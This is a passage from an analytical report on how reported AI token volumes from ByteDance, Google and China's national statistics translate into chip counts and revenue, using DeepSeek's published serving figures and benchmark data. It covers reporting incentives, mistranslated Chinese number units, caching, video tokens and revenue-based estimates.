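The firms' figures nearly agree for ByteDance, whose leading models were available mainly through its own cloud, but differ for Alibaba, whose models also run elsewhere. Frost & Sullivan's volumes come from companies' survey answers, so the ByteDance figures may be close partly by luck.

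Press coverage often omits these distinctions. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) presents IDC's forecast of 40,000 trillion tokens as China's total consumption. That averages 110 trillion a day, but the same article reports that national use had already passed 140 trillion a day in March, so the forecast makes sense only for public clouds.

### Incentives to report large numbers

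ByteDance chooses when to publish its totals. Tan announced the 180 trillion figure at the conference where Volcano Engine launched Doubao 2.1 Pro, and the 120 trillion figure on the day it opened public testing of its Seedance 2.0 video model to business users, according to GMT Eight's *The daily average consumption of Doubao Token has increased 1000 times* (2026). This is not unusual, but a company that picks its dates can wait for a good month and stay silent after a bad one, so a series like this is unlikely to show a fall even if one happened.

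Volcano Engine's customer counts have also been described inconsistently. In April, it counted customers whose *cumulative* use exceeded a trillion tokens. In June, Securities Times reported more than 200 customers with *annual* use above that level, and compared them with the same figure of 100 for the end of 2025. Journalists may have introduced the change, but no published accounts would settle it. ByteDance is private, and audited financial statements don't include token counts anywhere. Google at least gives its API rate to investors, who could sue if it were false.

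Chinese officials have a different motive, because they are trying to build a market around the token. In August 2026 Liu called the token a yardstick for pricing, trading and settling payments for AI services, according to TMTPost's *Token demand is growing explosively* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) found problems in other statistics from the government's drive to build a data market. Some of the trading volumes given for China's data exchanges conflicted, and the sources were often unclear about whether a number was annual or cumulative.

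Local governments have begun to advertise tokens as industrial output. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026) announces a site that can produce 1.4 trillion tokens a day, with a target of 10 trillion. These figures measure capacity, so adding them to a national count of tokens processed would overstate use.

Employers can also push up token totals. Yang describes token use becoming a performance target for companies and their staff, and mentions Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's suggestion that engineers should have annual token budgets worth half their salaries. Yang cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, and gives the example of negotiation bots on shopping sites that haggle with each other and achieve nothing.

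This kind of waste distorts an estimate of chips less than a false or double count does, because a pointless conversation between two bots still runs on real hardware and so counts toward the load. The waste matters more when estimating what a country gains from its AI, or how much work the AI's owners could drop in an emergency.

### Mistranslated numbers

The Chinese language groups large numbers by powers of ten thousand. *Wan* means ten thousand, *yi* means a hundred million, and *wanyi* means a trillion. Translators who confuse these units can be off by several orders of magnitude.

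GMT Eight's report on Doubao in April 2026 gives daily use as 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 120 trillion. The same passage describes thousandfold growth from 120 billion, which comes to 120 trillion. GMT Eight's *Exponential growth* (2026) gives the official total for 2025 as 2.11 trillion, one ten-thousandth of the correct figure, and presents it as a forecast. The article also gives daily use at the end of that year as 100 trillion, which is more than its total for the whole year. GMT Eight published the correct total three days later.

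Readers of English versions of Chinese reports could mistake token counts for request counts. The Chinese reports usually describe token use as *diaoyong liang*, or "call volume", and some add a counting word that means "times". The English versions then refer to trillions of "token calls", but a single request often contains thousands of tokens.

An analyst can catch most of these errors by checking each figure against the growth rate beside it, but one who collects numbers automatically from English-language reports could easily miss them.

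### Are the trends still informative?

Tan calls token use a core indicator of how fast AI is developing. The best argument for the companies' figures is that an error by a constant factor does not affect the growth rate. If Doubao's count is always twice the true number, a tenfold rise in the count still means a tenfold rise in tokens used.

Doubao's series is fairly consistent. The multiples Volcano Engine has announced match its reported volumes. 180 trillion is 1,500 times the 0.12 trillion of May 2024 and 11 times the 16.4 trillion of May 2025. This shows only that the company has kept the same starting figures, but the series also has no sudden breaks. Google's two series also move together. API traffic was just under a quarter of its monthly total in October 2025 and between 22% and 30% in the spring of 2026, depending on which quarter's API rate is compared with the May total.

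The national series isn't consistent over time because its coverage seems to have changed at least twice, in early 2025 and again with the 500 trillion figure. During 2025, public-cloud use grew sixfold by IDC's count, use of Doubao grew more than tenfold, and the official total grew a hundredfold. The first two figures can both be right if ByteDance's first-party use grew faster than its cloud sales. The hundredfold rise can't be the country's real growth rate, for the reasons given above.

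Even a consistent series shows only growth in tokens, and physical measures have grown much more slowly. China's computing capacity for AI rose by 50.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026), while CAICT's count of tokens roughly quadrupled. Internet data services used just over 40% more electricity in 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to National Business Daily's *China's daily token use has grown a thousandfold* (2026), although that category includes a great deal of ordinary computing. If both the capacity figure and CAICT's count are right, each unit of installed capacity was processing about 2.7 times as many tokens in June as in December. That would mean either that many of the chips had been idle or busy with training, or that the average token now needed much less computation.

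## How much computing does a reported token represent?

Processing a token takes roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each active parameter (a learned number in the model's weights that is used for that token).

Many large models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek's V3, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). It therefore needs about 74 billion operations per token, compared with 1.3 trillion for a model of the same size that used all its parameters.

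The number of agents that a given amount of hardware can run depends heavily on model size. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published both its token volume and the number of chips that served it. In early 2025 it described the system that ran V3 and its reasoning model, R1. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* and DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduce that account, with the same figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. The system processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion (56.3%) of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output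 tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers, or nodes, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

$$\frac{608 \text{ billion} + 168 \text{ billion}}{226.75 \times 8} \approx 428 \text{ million tokens per chip per day}$$

At that rate, the largest reported totals convert into chips as follows:

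| Reported total | Tokens a day | H800s at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao, June 2026 | 180 trillion | 420,000 |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 245,000 |
| China, June 2026 | 500 trillion | 1.2 million |

This assumes that every company runs models like DeepSeek's, handles similar requests, and uses the same chips with equally good software. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, so its figure is only an equivalent number of those chips. The results are also averages over the day, and a company needs more chips than the average to cover its busiest hours.

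As a check, the formula from the first section gives 74 billion operations per token, or 1.33 × 10²⁵ operations a day for Doubao's 180 trillion daily tokens. An H800 running constantly at its rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second would do 1.71 × 10²⁰ operations a day, so 78,000 chips could handle the whole load. That is less than a fifth of the 420,000 that DeepSeek's experience suggests.

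The real gap is wider because cached tokens need almost no new arithmetic. DeepSeek's chips had to compute only 434 billion of the day's 776 billion tokens, so they ran at about 10% of their rated speed.

DeepSeek also reported that a node doing prefill handled an average of 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, and a node doing decode generated an average of 14,800 output tokens a second. By the same arithmetic, the chips reached about 15% of their rated speed in prefill and 7% in decode.

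Decode is slower mainly because of memory. A mixture-of-experts model reduces arithmetic but doesn't save much memory traffic when it serves many people at once. As Aleph Alpha explains, different users' tokens activate different experts, so with a large batch the chips may have to load close to the full 671 billion parameters. The chips also have to exchange data across nodes, which the H800's slower links hinder.

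Part of the gap comes from leaving out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones in its context. DeepSeek's output tokens had 4,989 tokens of context on average. At that length, the attention formula that Epoch AI uses adds roughly 80 billion operations to each output token, which more than doubles the arithmetic. With attention included, DeepSeek's chips ran at about 15% of their rated speed overall.

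Calculations from chip specifications also overestimate inference speed under test conditions. Epoch AI's theoretical model overestimated speeds in benchmark runs fivefold on average, even though it already accounted for memory. To match the runs, Epoch AI had to assume that chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that each token takes a further 5 milliseconds.

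### Input, output and cached tokens

DeepSeek's node speeds also show how the work divides between input and output. At 14,800 tokens a second per node, a day's output would occupy 131 nodes. At 73,700 tokens a second, the input would occupy 96. The total of 227 matches the reported average. Output made up 22% of the tokens but used 58% of the chips. Generating one output token took as much chip time as reading five average input tokens, or just over two uncached ones.

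If cached tokens cost nothing, the number of H800s needed for any other mix of tokens is:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{output tokens per day}}{160 \text{ million}} + \frac{\text{uncached input tokens per day}}{348 \text{ million}}$$

Doubao would need about 270,000 chips if output made up 5% of its tokens, and 680,000 if it made up half. Coding agents probably have a low output share because they read long files and write short edits. Reasoning models raise the share.

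The share of input that is cached matters about as much. With the same share of output as DeepSeek, Doubao would need 650,000 chips if it cached nothing and 260,000 if it cached 95% of its input. Agents such as the coding agent in the second section, which sends the same 50,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, could reach 95%.

These figures assume that Doubao's count includes cached tokens. If ByteDance leaves them out, every token in the count had to be computed. With DeepSeek's mix of uncached input and output, processing the 180 trillion tokens would then take 750,000 chips.

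Caching also depends on storage. Long conversations strain the chips' own memory, so providers have to move parts of the cache to slower memory or solid-state drives, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA, which sells storage, and the cloud company Nebius. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on an eight-chip server with 512 coding sessions open at once. When the server could keep its cache only in the chips' own memory, it ran out of room, and 60% of its prefill work went to recomputing text it had processed earlier in the same session. Adding a shared pool of solid-state storage raised output per chip 3.7-fold. WEKA had an interest in that result, but the mechanism is simple. An outside analyst has no way to know which setup a company uses.

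### Context length and speed of reply

The two-operations rule produces the same estimate for a token at the start of a conversation and one at the end, but the later token requires more computing because of attention. Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's calculation, has 32 billion active parameters, so its weights account for 64 billion operations per token. During prefill, attention adds about 16 billion operations for a token with 8,000 others before it, and about 256 billion for a token with 128,000 before it, which is four times as many as the weights account for.

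Long contexts also take up memory. Kimi's cache needs about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token conversation, and the chips must read that whole cache to generate each new token. With 110 such conversations in a batch, the chips read as much cache as model weights.

Agents reach these lengths in ordinary use. NVIDIA (2026) published data on the coding and office tasks in MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th.

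Context length has less effect on how much computing a reported token represents when the total includes input. As the first section described, Epoch AI estimated that the same chips could generate 40 times as many output tokens with short inputs as with long ones. But each long request also adds 128,000 input tokens to the count. Including input, the same estimates come to 180 billion tokens a second for 8,000-token inputs, 156 billion for 25,000 and 65 billion for 128,000, a range of less than threefold. This reduces the uncertainty in converting Google's monthly total into computing, since Epoch AI thinks the total very likely includes both input and output.

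Faster replies also reduce a rack's total output, because the provider has to serve fewer people at once. In the simplest version of Epoch AI's model, a rack with 87 users produces only a seventh as many tokens as the same rack with 870. The range is even wider in benchmark runs that Nexithon Technologies reports for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. A system handling 1,536 requests at once generated 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user, and the slowest tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for a first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to 804.

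DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, well below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum for comfortable service. This slow speed let DeepSeek get more tokens from each chip, so a company running the same model at a normal speed would have needed more H800s to produce as many tokens.

### Reasoning tokens and tokenizers

Reasoning tokens complicate the conversion because a published total may leave them out. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 300-token answer, counting only the answer would miss about 91% of the output. None of the published totals comes with a definition that makes clear whether reasoning tokens are included. R1 is a reasoning model, so DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens presumably include its reasoning.

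Companies also split text into tokens differently. Each model's tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary of text fragments, and a vocabulary with more Chinese fragments needs fewer tokens for the same Chinese sentence. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it gave the example of a Chinese sentence that took 24 tokens, down from 34 with the earlier tokenizer.

Differences between tokenizers make it harder to compare how much text two companies process, but they hardly affect estimates of how many chips the tokens require. A model with an inefficient tokenizer runs more times to process the same page, and its higher token count reflects that extra work.

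### Video

Volcano Engine charges for generated video by the token. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared* gives the formula it uses for its Seedance models:

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{\text{seconds of input and output video} \times \text{width} \times \text{height} \times \text{frames per second}}{1{,}024}$$

A video token is a block of 1,024 pixels, such as a 32-by-32 square, in a single frame. At 24 frames a second, one second of 480p video comes to 10,044 tokens and one second of 1280 × 720 video to 21,600, according to Segmind's *How Video Token Pricing Actually Works*. By the same formula, a second of full high definition video (1920 × 1080) would come to 48,600.

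Volcano Engine's own example is close to the 720p figure. The company says on its website that a 15-second video from Seedance 2.0 uses about 308,880 tokens, or 20,592 a second, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). The formula gives exactly that rate for a frame of 1248 × 704 pixels.

A single short clip can thus add as many tokens as two or three novels. If Doubao's total counts video in this way, 58 million such clips a day would account for a tenth of its 180 trillion tokens. Video would account for half at about 290 million clips a day, more than one for each of the Doubao app's roughly 200 million daily users. Video is therefore unlikely to make up most of the total, although business customers could generate clips in bulk, and higher resolutions would lower the number needed.

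The formula is a billing rule, so it doesn't measure how much computation each video token takes. Video generators typically start from random noise and refine the whole clip over many passes, which multiplies the computation. They also compress the video first, which reduces it. The price suggests that video tokens aren't especially cheap to produce. According to TechNode (2026), Volcano Engine charges 46 yuan (more than $6) per million tokens for generating video without a video input. Kimi K2.6's developer charges $4 per million output tokens. But prices also reflect profit margins and competition.

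### What newer chips and software can do

Benchmarks suggest that DeepSeek's 428 million tokens per chip would be a poor result today. Even in May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* reported higher speeds from DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s. Each eight-chip node processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second, compared with about 32,000 uncached input tokens and 14,800 output tokens in DeepSeek's own service. The test used 2,000-token inputs and a steady load, and H100s have faster links than DeepSeek's H800s. One would expect a benchmark to outperform a public service by about this much, 50 to 60%.

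The newest chips generate tokens much faster than older ones. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports that AMD's MI455X generated 21,333 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1 in an MLPerf test in November 2026. An H800 doing decode for DeepSeek averaged 1,850 a second. The AMD test ran in offline mode, which supplies all the questions at once and sets no limit on how long a user waits, so a live service would get fewer tokens a second from the same chip.

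The gains are larger still for agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia's GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 on this index for agent work, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the GB300 was 20 times as fast as chips from the H100's generation on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark of agent work.

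Memory explains much of the difference. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for the caches of about 31 conversations of 128,000 tokens, or four per chip. A 72-chip GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes and holds the weights only once, which leaves room for about 4,500 such conversations, or 63 per chip, so it can work on much larger batches. Operators can reduce the difference by spreading one model across several H100 servers, but the links between servers are slower than those inside a rack. The faster links inside a rack also add capacity of their own. Nexithon Technologies reports that Epoch AI's index gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip of the same generation in a group of eight.

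Vera Rubin extends the trend, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the test. In MLPerf Endpoints, NVIDIA compared it with the GB300 running Kimi K3, a newer Kimi model, at a minimum of 50 tokens a second for each user. Thirty-two Vera Rubin chips generated 41,414 tokens a second and 48 GB300s generated 2,210, a 28-fold difference per chip and about 11-fold per kilowatt. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of up to 30-fold per megawatt in an earlier NVIDIA test with recorded coding sessions. The MLPerf comparison may overstate the new chip's advantage. The GB300 system handled only 48 requests at once and generated 46 tokens a second per chip, less than a third of what Epoch AI's model implies for Kimi K2.6 with its longest inputs and a lower minimum speed.

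Software can change how much computing a token represents, even on the same hardware. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that doubleAI's optimised code served a DeepSeek model three times as fast at peak as vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same Nvidia B200 chips. Gains can be far larger when a model is new and the software for it is immature. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's engineers improved performance on DeepSeek V4 more than 100-fold within 26 days of its release.

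Speculative decoding works with almost any model. A small draft model proposes several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a fixed batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, and thinks most major providers already use it.

### How far the estimate for Doubao could move

The table starts from DeepSeek's rate and changes one assumption at a time. The model sizes and video figures are illustrative, because ByteDance has published neither. The model-size calculation assumes that chip time rises in proportion to active parameters.

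| Assumption | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's day, unchanged | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Output is 5% or 50% of tokens | 270,000 | 680,000 |
| 95% or none of the input is cached | 260,000 | 650,000 |
| 10 billion or 100 billion active parameters | 110,000 | 1.1 million |
| GB300s, each worth 25 or 2.5 H800s | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| Video is 10% of tokens, each needing a tenth of the average computation or ten times as much | 380,000 | 800,000 |

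Newer chips have the largest effect, but the figure of 17,000 is too low for Doubao. The factor of 25 applies to agents with long contexts, which H100s handle badly, while DeepSeek's chips were serving fairly short conversations. A more direct calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, which imply that Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s can each process 4.6 billion tokens a day with 8,000-token inputs, or 1.6 billion with 128,000-token inputs. At those rates, Doubao would need between 39,000 and 110,000 of these chips, running at full load and without caching.

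Combining the assumptions widens the range to a factor of 100. Doubao would need 22,000 H800s with 10 billion active parameters, 5% output and 95% caching, but 2.2 million with 100 billion active parameters, 50% output and no caching. These estimates don't account for newer chips or video.

The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a narrower range is more useful. Suppose that model size could change the result by a factor of two either way, and the mix of output and cached tokens by a factor of 1.6. Suppose also that better software since February 2025 has cut the number of chips needed by between 0% and 60%. If these errors are independent, Doubao's June total would need about 270,000 H800s, with a range of 100,000 to 700,000. China's 500 trillion would need 280,000 to 1.9 million. These ranges leave out any error in the reported totals, and another analyst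 could reasonably choose different values for each factor.

### Why the same token count stands for fewer chips each year

In November 2026, Epoch AI's Jason Li combined the new index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to get the growth rates in the first section, 4.6-fold for agent work and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. A unit of raw computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6), because newer chips made up more of the total.

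Epoch AI had reached a different answer in May 2026, when it estimated that capacity for a fixed model and context length was growing 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as raw computing. That estimate covered only Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and projected their capacity from trends in computing and memory speed. The November analysis compared different generations of chips, so it included older chips' poor performance with long contexts. It is the better guide for agents, but the gain for short chats is probably smaller than its estimate.

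Better software and smaller models also increase the number of tokens each chip can produce. Epoch AI notes that the smaller, cheaper models of one year quickly match the best of the year before, so a company can move routine requests to them without making its product worse. Larger models, longer contexts and higher reply speeds reduce the number of tokens per chip. A company that moves its users from short chats to agents may get fewer output tokens from each chip even as its hardware improves.

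These gains help explain why China's tokens per unit of computing capacity seemed to rise 2.7-fold in six months, as described in the previous section. If Chinese hardware had improved at the world rate, better chips would account for a factor of about 1.3. Software, caching and smaller models would have to account for the remaining factor of about two, which is plausible given that agents were spreading at the time. Chinese companies have less access to Nvidia's newest chips, though, so their hardware gains may have been smaller.

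Assuming a fixed number of tokens per chip therefore exaggerates growth in chips. At DeepSeek's rate, Doubao's rise from 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025 to 180 trillion in June 2026 looks like an 11-fold increase, from 38,000 to 420,000 H800s. If each unit of computing could process 1.8 times as many tokens by June 2026, ByteDance would have needed only six times as much computing. If better software had also doubled the tokens processed per unit, it would have needed about three times as much.

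## What does inference revenue reveal about capacity?

Auditors check a public company's revenue but not its token counts, so revenue from selling models might look like a firmer starting point for estimating load. An analyst would divide the revenue by the average price to get the number of tokens sold, then divide again by the share of its tokens that the company sells:

$$\text{total tokens} = \frac{\text{model revenue}}{\text{average price per token} \times \text{share sold}}$$

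A company that earns $100 million a month at an average of $2 per million tokens sells 50 trillion tokens a month. It processes 200 trillion tokens in total if it sells a quarter of them, or 100 trillion if it sells half. Companies rarely publish the share they sell or their average price. List prices are only a rough guide because input, output and cached tokens cost different amounts and large customers negotiate discounts.

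### Where the chain breaks

Many uses of AI chips bring in no payment per token:

| Use | Where the money appears | Problem for an estimate of load |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbots | In advertising or commissions, or nowhere | Model revenue misses the load |
| Subscriptions | In a fixed monthly fee | Light and heavy users pay the same |
| Chip rental | In cloud revenue, by the hour | Customers also pay for idle chips and for training |
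| Resale | In the accounts of several companies | The same work counts more than once |
| Ordinary cloud services | In cloud revenue | The revenue involves no AI models |
| First-party use | In the company's other products, or nowhere | Model revenue misses the load |

Resale can cause the same spending to be counted more than once. Suppose a programmer pays $20 for a coding app, whose maker pays $12 of that to a model developer, which pays $6 to a cloud company for chips. The three companies report a total of $38 in revenue from a $20 purchase. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* warns that some developers' revenue is inflated in a similar way, because Anthropic shares its revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI must pass 20% to Microsoft until 2030. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that removes such duplicates and puts the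 whole generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

First-party use can grow quickly without producing any revenue. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. This use earns OpenAI nothing directly, but it occupies the same kinds of chips as customers' requests.

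### How much of its load Google sells

API customers accounted for roughly 26% of the tokens Google processed in May 2026. Google's model APIs handled 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter of 2026 and about 22 billion in the second, so 19 billion is a reasonable estimate for May. That comes to 27 trillion tokens a day, or 830 trillion a month, out of a total of 3.2 quadrillion across all Google products.

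The paid share of tokens could be higher or lower than the API's 26%. Subscriptions to the Gemini app and to business software cover some of the other 74%, but Google also lets developers try its API without charge, so some of the 26% may be free. If search pages use smaller models than business customers do, the API's share of computing is probably higher than its share of tokens.

Much of the rest probably serves Google's search engine. AI Mode, its conversational version of search, had passed 1 billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Pichai. Google earns money from search mainly through advertising. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue from search and related products at $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier. But Google's total token count had grown almost sevenfold in the year to May. Google earned large sums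 from search long before it added AI answers, so an analyst can't estimate token volume from search revenue.

### What Google Cloud's revenue includes

*Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% in a year. The division sells storage, databases and security software as well as AI, and 18 of its product lines each bring in more than $1 billion a year. In explaining the result, its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that customers who build agents also buy ordinary computing, storage and databases for them. AI therefore also raises revenue from products whose sales have no fixed relation to token volume.

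The $30.7 billion also includes hardware. Google used to offer its TPU chips only through its own cloud, but it now sells complete TPU systems for customers' own data centres. Kurian said these sales contributed meaningfully to growth but gave no amount. After Google records a sale, the customer controls the chips and may run models on them for years. That work adds nothing to Google's API count unless the customer is running Google's models through Google's service.

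Future revenue raises a similar problem. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of signed contracts includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, an infrastructure company in which Google owns a minority stake. Crux AI will offer TPU systems to its own customers. If one of those customers sells model access, three companies will record revenue connected with the same chips.

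Dividing Google Cloud's revenue by its API tokens shows how much the two differ in scope. At 32 billion tokens a minute, the API would process about 4.2 quadrillion tokens in a 92-day quarter. If those tokens accounted for all of Google Cloud's revenue, the average price would be $7.24 per million tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million, the API would have earned $4.2 billion, or 14% of the division's revenue. The share would be 7% at $0.50 and 28% at $2. Google publishes no figure that would show which of these prices is closest to the actual average.

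Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the division's revenue only doubled. Spending on AI alone may have grown at a rate closer to that of token volume. Kurian said that companies already using Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for business agents, in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later.

Estimates of Google's chips also suggest that API traffic is a small part of its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so Google Cloud's half would be about 2 million. The API traffic of May 2026 would need only 64,000 H800s at the rate DeepSeek achieved in February 2025.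 Even if Google's models needed ten times as much computing per token, the API would use less than a third of the 2 million. Customers such as Anthropic, which rent chips by the hour, probably use much of the rest. Google does not report how many tokens those customers process or how much of the time their chips sit idle.

### ByteDance gives most of its tokens away

In the first half of 2026, the Doubao app earned less than 1 million yuan (about $147,000) a day from more than 200 million daily users, mainly in commissions on shopping, according to a LatePost report cited by Phoenix Tech. That is less than 0.005 yuan per user a day, or under a tenth of a US cent. The figure may already be out of date. China Daily reports that rising computing costs led ByteDance to consider charging users, and Semafor's *Chinese AI companies aim to serve businesses* (2026) says the company had a tiered pricing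 system by the end of July.

ByteDance doesn't publish the app's token count, so outsiders can't calculate its revenue per token. If the app used 100 trillion of Doubao's 180 trillion daily tokens, it would earn at most 0.01 yuan per million tokens. An analyst who knew only the app's revenue would have no reason to suspect it needed many chips.

Volcano Engine's model sales allow a better calculation. They were around 1.5 billion yuan ($221 million) in 2025, according to Cheng in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*. The market share IDC reports for Volcano Engine implies that it handled about 960 trillion tokens for cloud customers that year, compared with about 8,800 trillion for all uses of Doubao.

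| Token count for 2025 | Trillion tokens | Revenue per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers, from IDC | 960 | 1.56 yuan ($0.23) |
| All Doubao use, interpolated | 8,800 | 0.17 yuan ($0.03) |

Only IDC's count matches the scope of the revenue. Dividing that revenue by all of Doubao's tokens would make ByteDance's prices look nine times lower than they were.

The average for 2026 will be very different because of video. At the end of 2025, Volcano Engine aimed for 10 billion yuan of model revenue in 2026. By April it had raised the target to 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), ten times its 2025 revenue. Tan Dai confirmed the higher target in an interview for Cheng's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, but would not give the actual revenue. He said that Seedance, the company's video model, accounted for more than half of model sales.

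By June, Seedance 2.0 was bringing in more than 1 billion yuan a month. At its list price of 46 yuan per million tokens, 1 billion yuan buys about 22 trillion tokens a month, or 0.7 trillion a day. More than half of Volcano Engine's model revenue thus came from a volume equal to about 0.4% of Doubao's daily tokens. Customers may pay a different price to make video from other video, and free users also generate clips, but even if the paid volume were three times this estimate, it would equal only about 1% of Doubao's daily tokens.

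The other models must have earned less than Seedance. If they earned 1 billion yuan a month at the 2025 average price, their customers would have used about 21 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance would then have sold about an eighth of Doubao's 180 trillion daily tokens, half the share that Google sold. This estimate uses an old average price, but it is close to the tenth that IDC's figures implied for December 2025. Revenue is more useful here for checking what a token count includes than for estimating load from scratch.

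High prices don't necessarily mean high computing costs. In *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, Cheng reports two outside estimates of Seedance 2.0's gross margin, 70% and 90%, and Tan's reply that the real margin was lower. A million video tokens would cost ByteDance 13.80 yuan to produce at a 70% margin and 4.60 yuan at 90%. The same revenue could therefore represent amounts of computing that differ at least threefold.

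ByteDance's own apps may also inflate Volcano Engine's sales. Cheng reports that even sister businesses such as the video editor CapCut get no discount on Seedance. If Volcano Engine counts their payments as revenue, its total includes first-party use.

Sales don't show where the chips are, either. Tan said almost half of Seedance's business came from overseas, but he did not say which data centres served those customers. A few weeks earlier, Wang wrote in *Monthly revenue over 1 billion yuan* that the revenue came mainly from China and parts of Asia, because ByteDance had not fully opened the overseas version.

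### Revenue depends on who gets the chips

The launch of Seedance 2.0 shows how a company can raise revenue by moving computing from one group of users to another. Over the Lunar New Year holiday in 2026, ByteDance offered the model in its consumer apps, and some people waited up to ten hours for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds. One of the apps, Dreamina, then let paying subscribers jump the queue. Wang reports that Volcano Engine gradually shifted its limited computing from free users towards businesses and guaranteed stable access to customers with contracts. From April, customers had to commit to at least 10 million yuan a year to get the full version.

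In the first section's example cluster, free chatbot accounts use 25 of the 60 units of load. If the owner sold those 25 units to paying customers instead, paid load would rise from 35 to 60. At the same prices, revenue would rise by 71%, although the cluster would have the same chips and do the same amount of work.

An estimate of Microsoft's capacity based on revenue from Azure, its cloud business, would miss the AI chips that the company uses for its own Copilot assistants and research. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in January 2026 that Azure's revenue would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if customers had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some of those chips for its own use.

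Tencent has also put its own products first. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that its chips would go first to uses with an immediate return, such as advertising and content recommendation. Better recommendations can increase Tencent's advertising revenue, but outsiders can't separate the chips' contribution from the effects of a larger audience or a stronger economy.

The same uncertainty affects estimates that start from chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

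### Is spending a better gauge?

A company pays for its chips whether they are serving paying customers, serving free users or sitting idle. For developers that rent most of their computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, spending should therefore track capacity more closely than revenue does.

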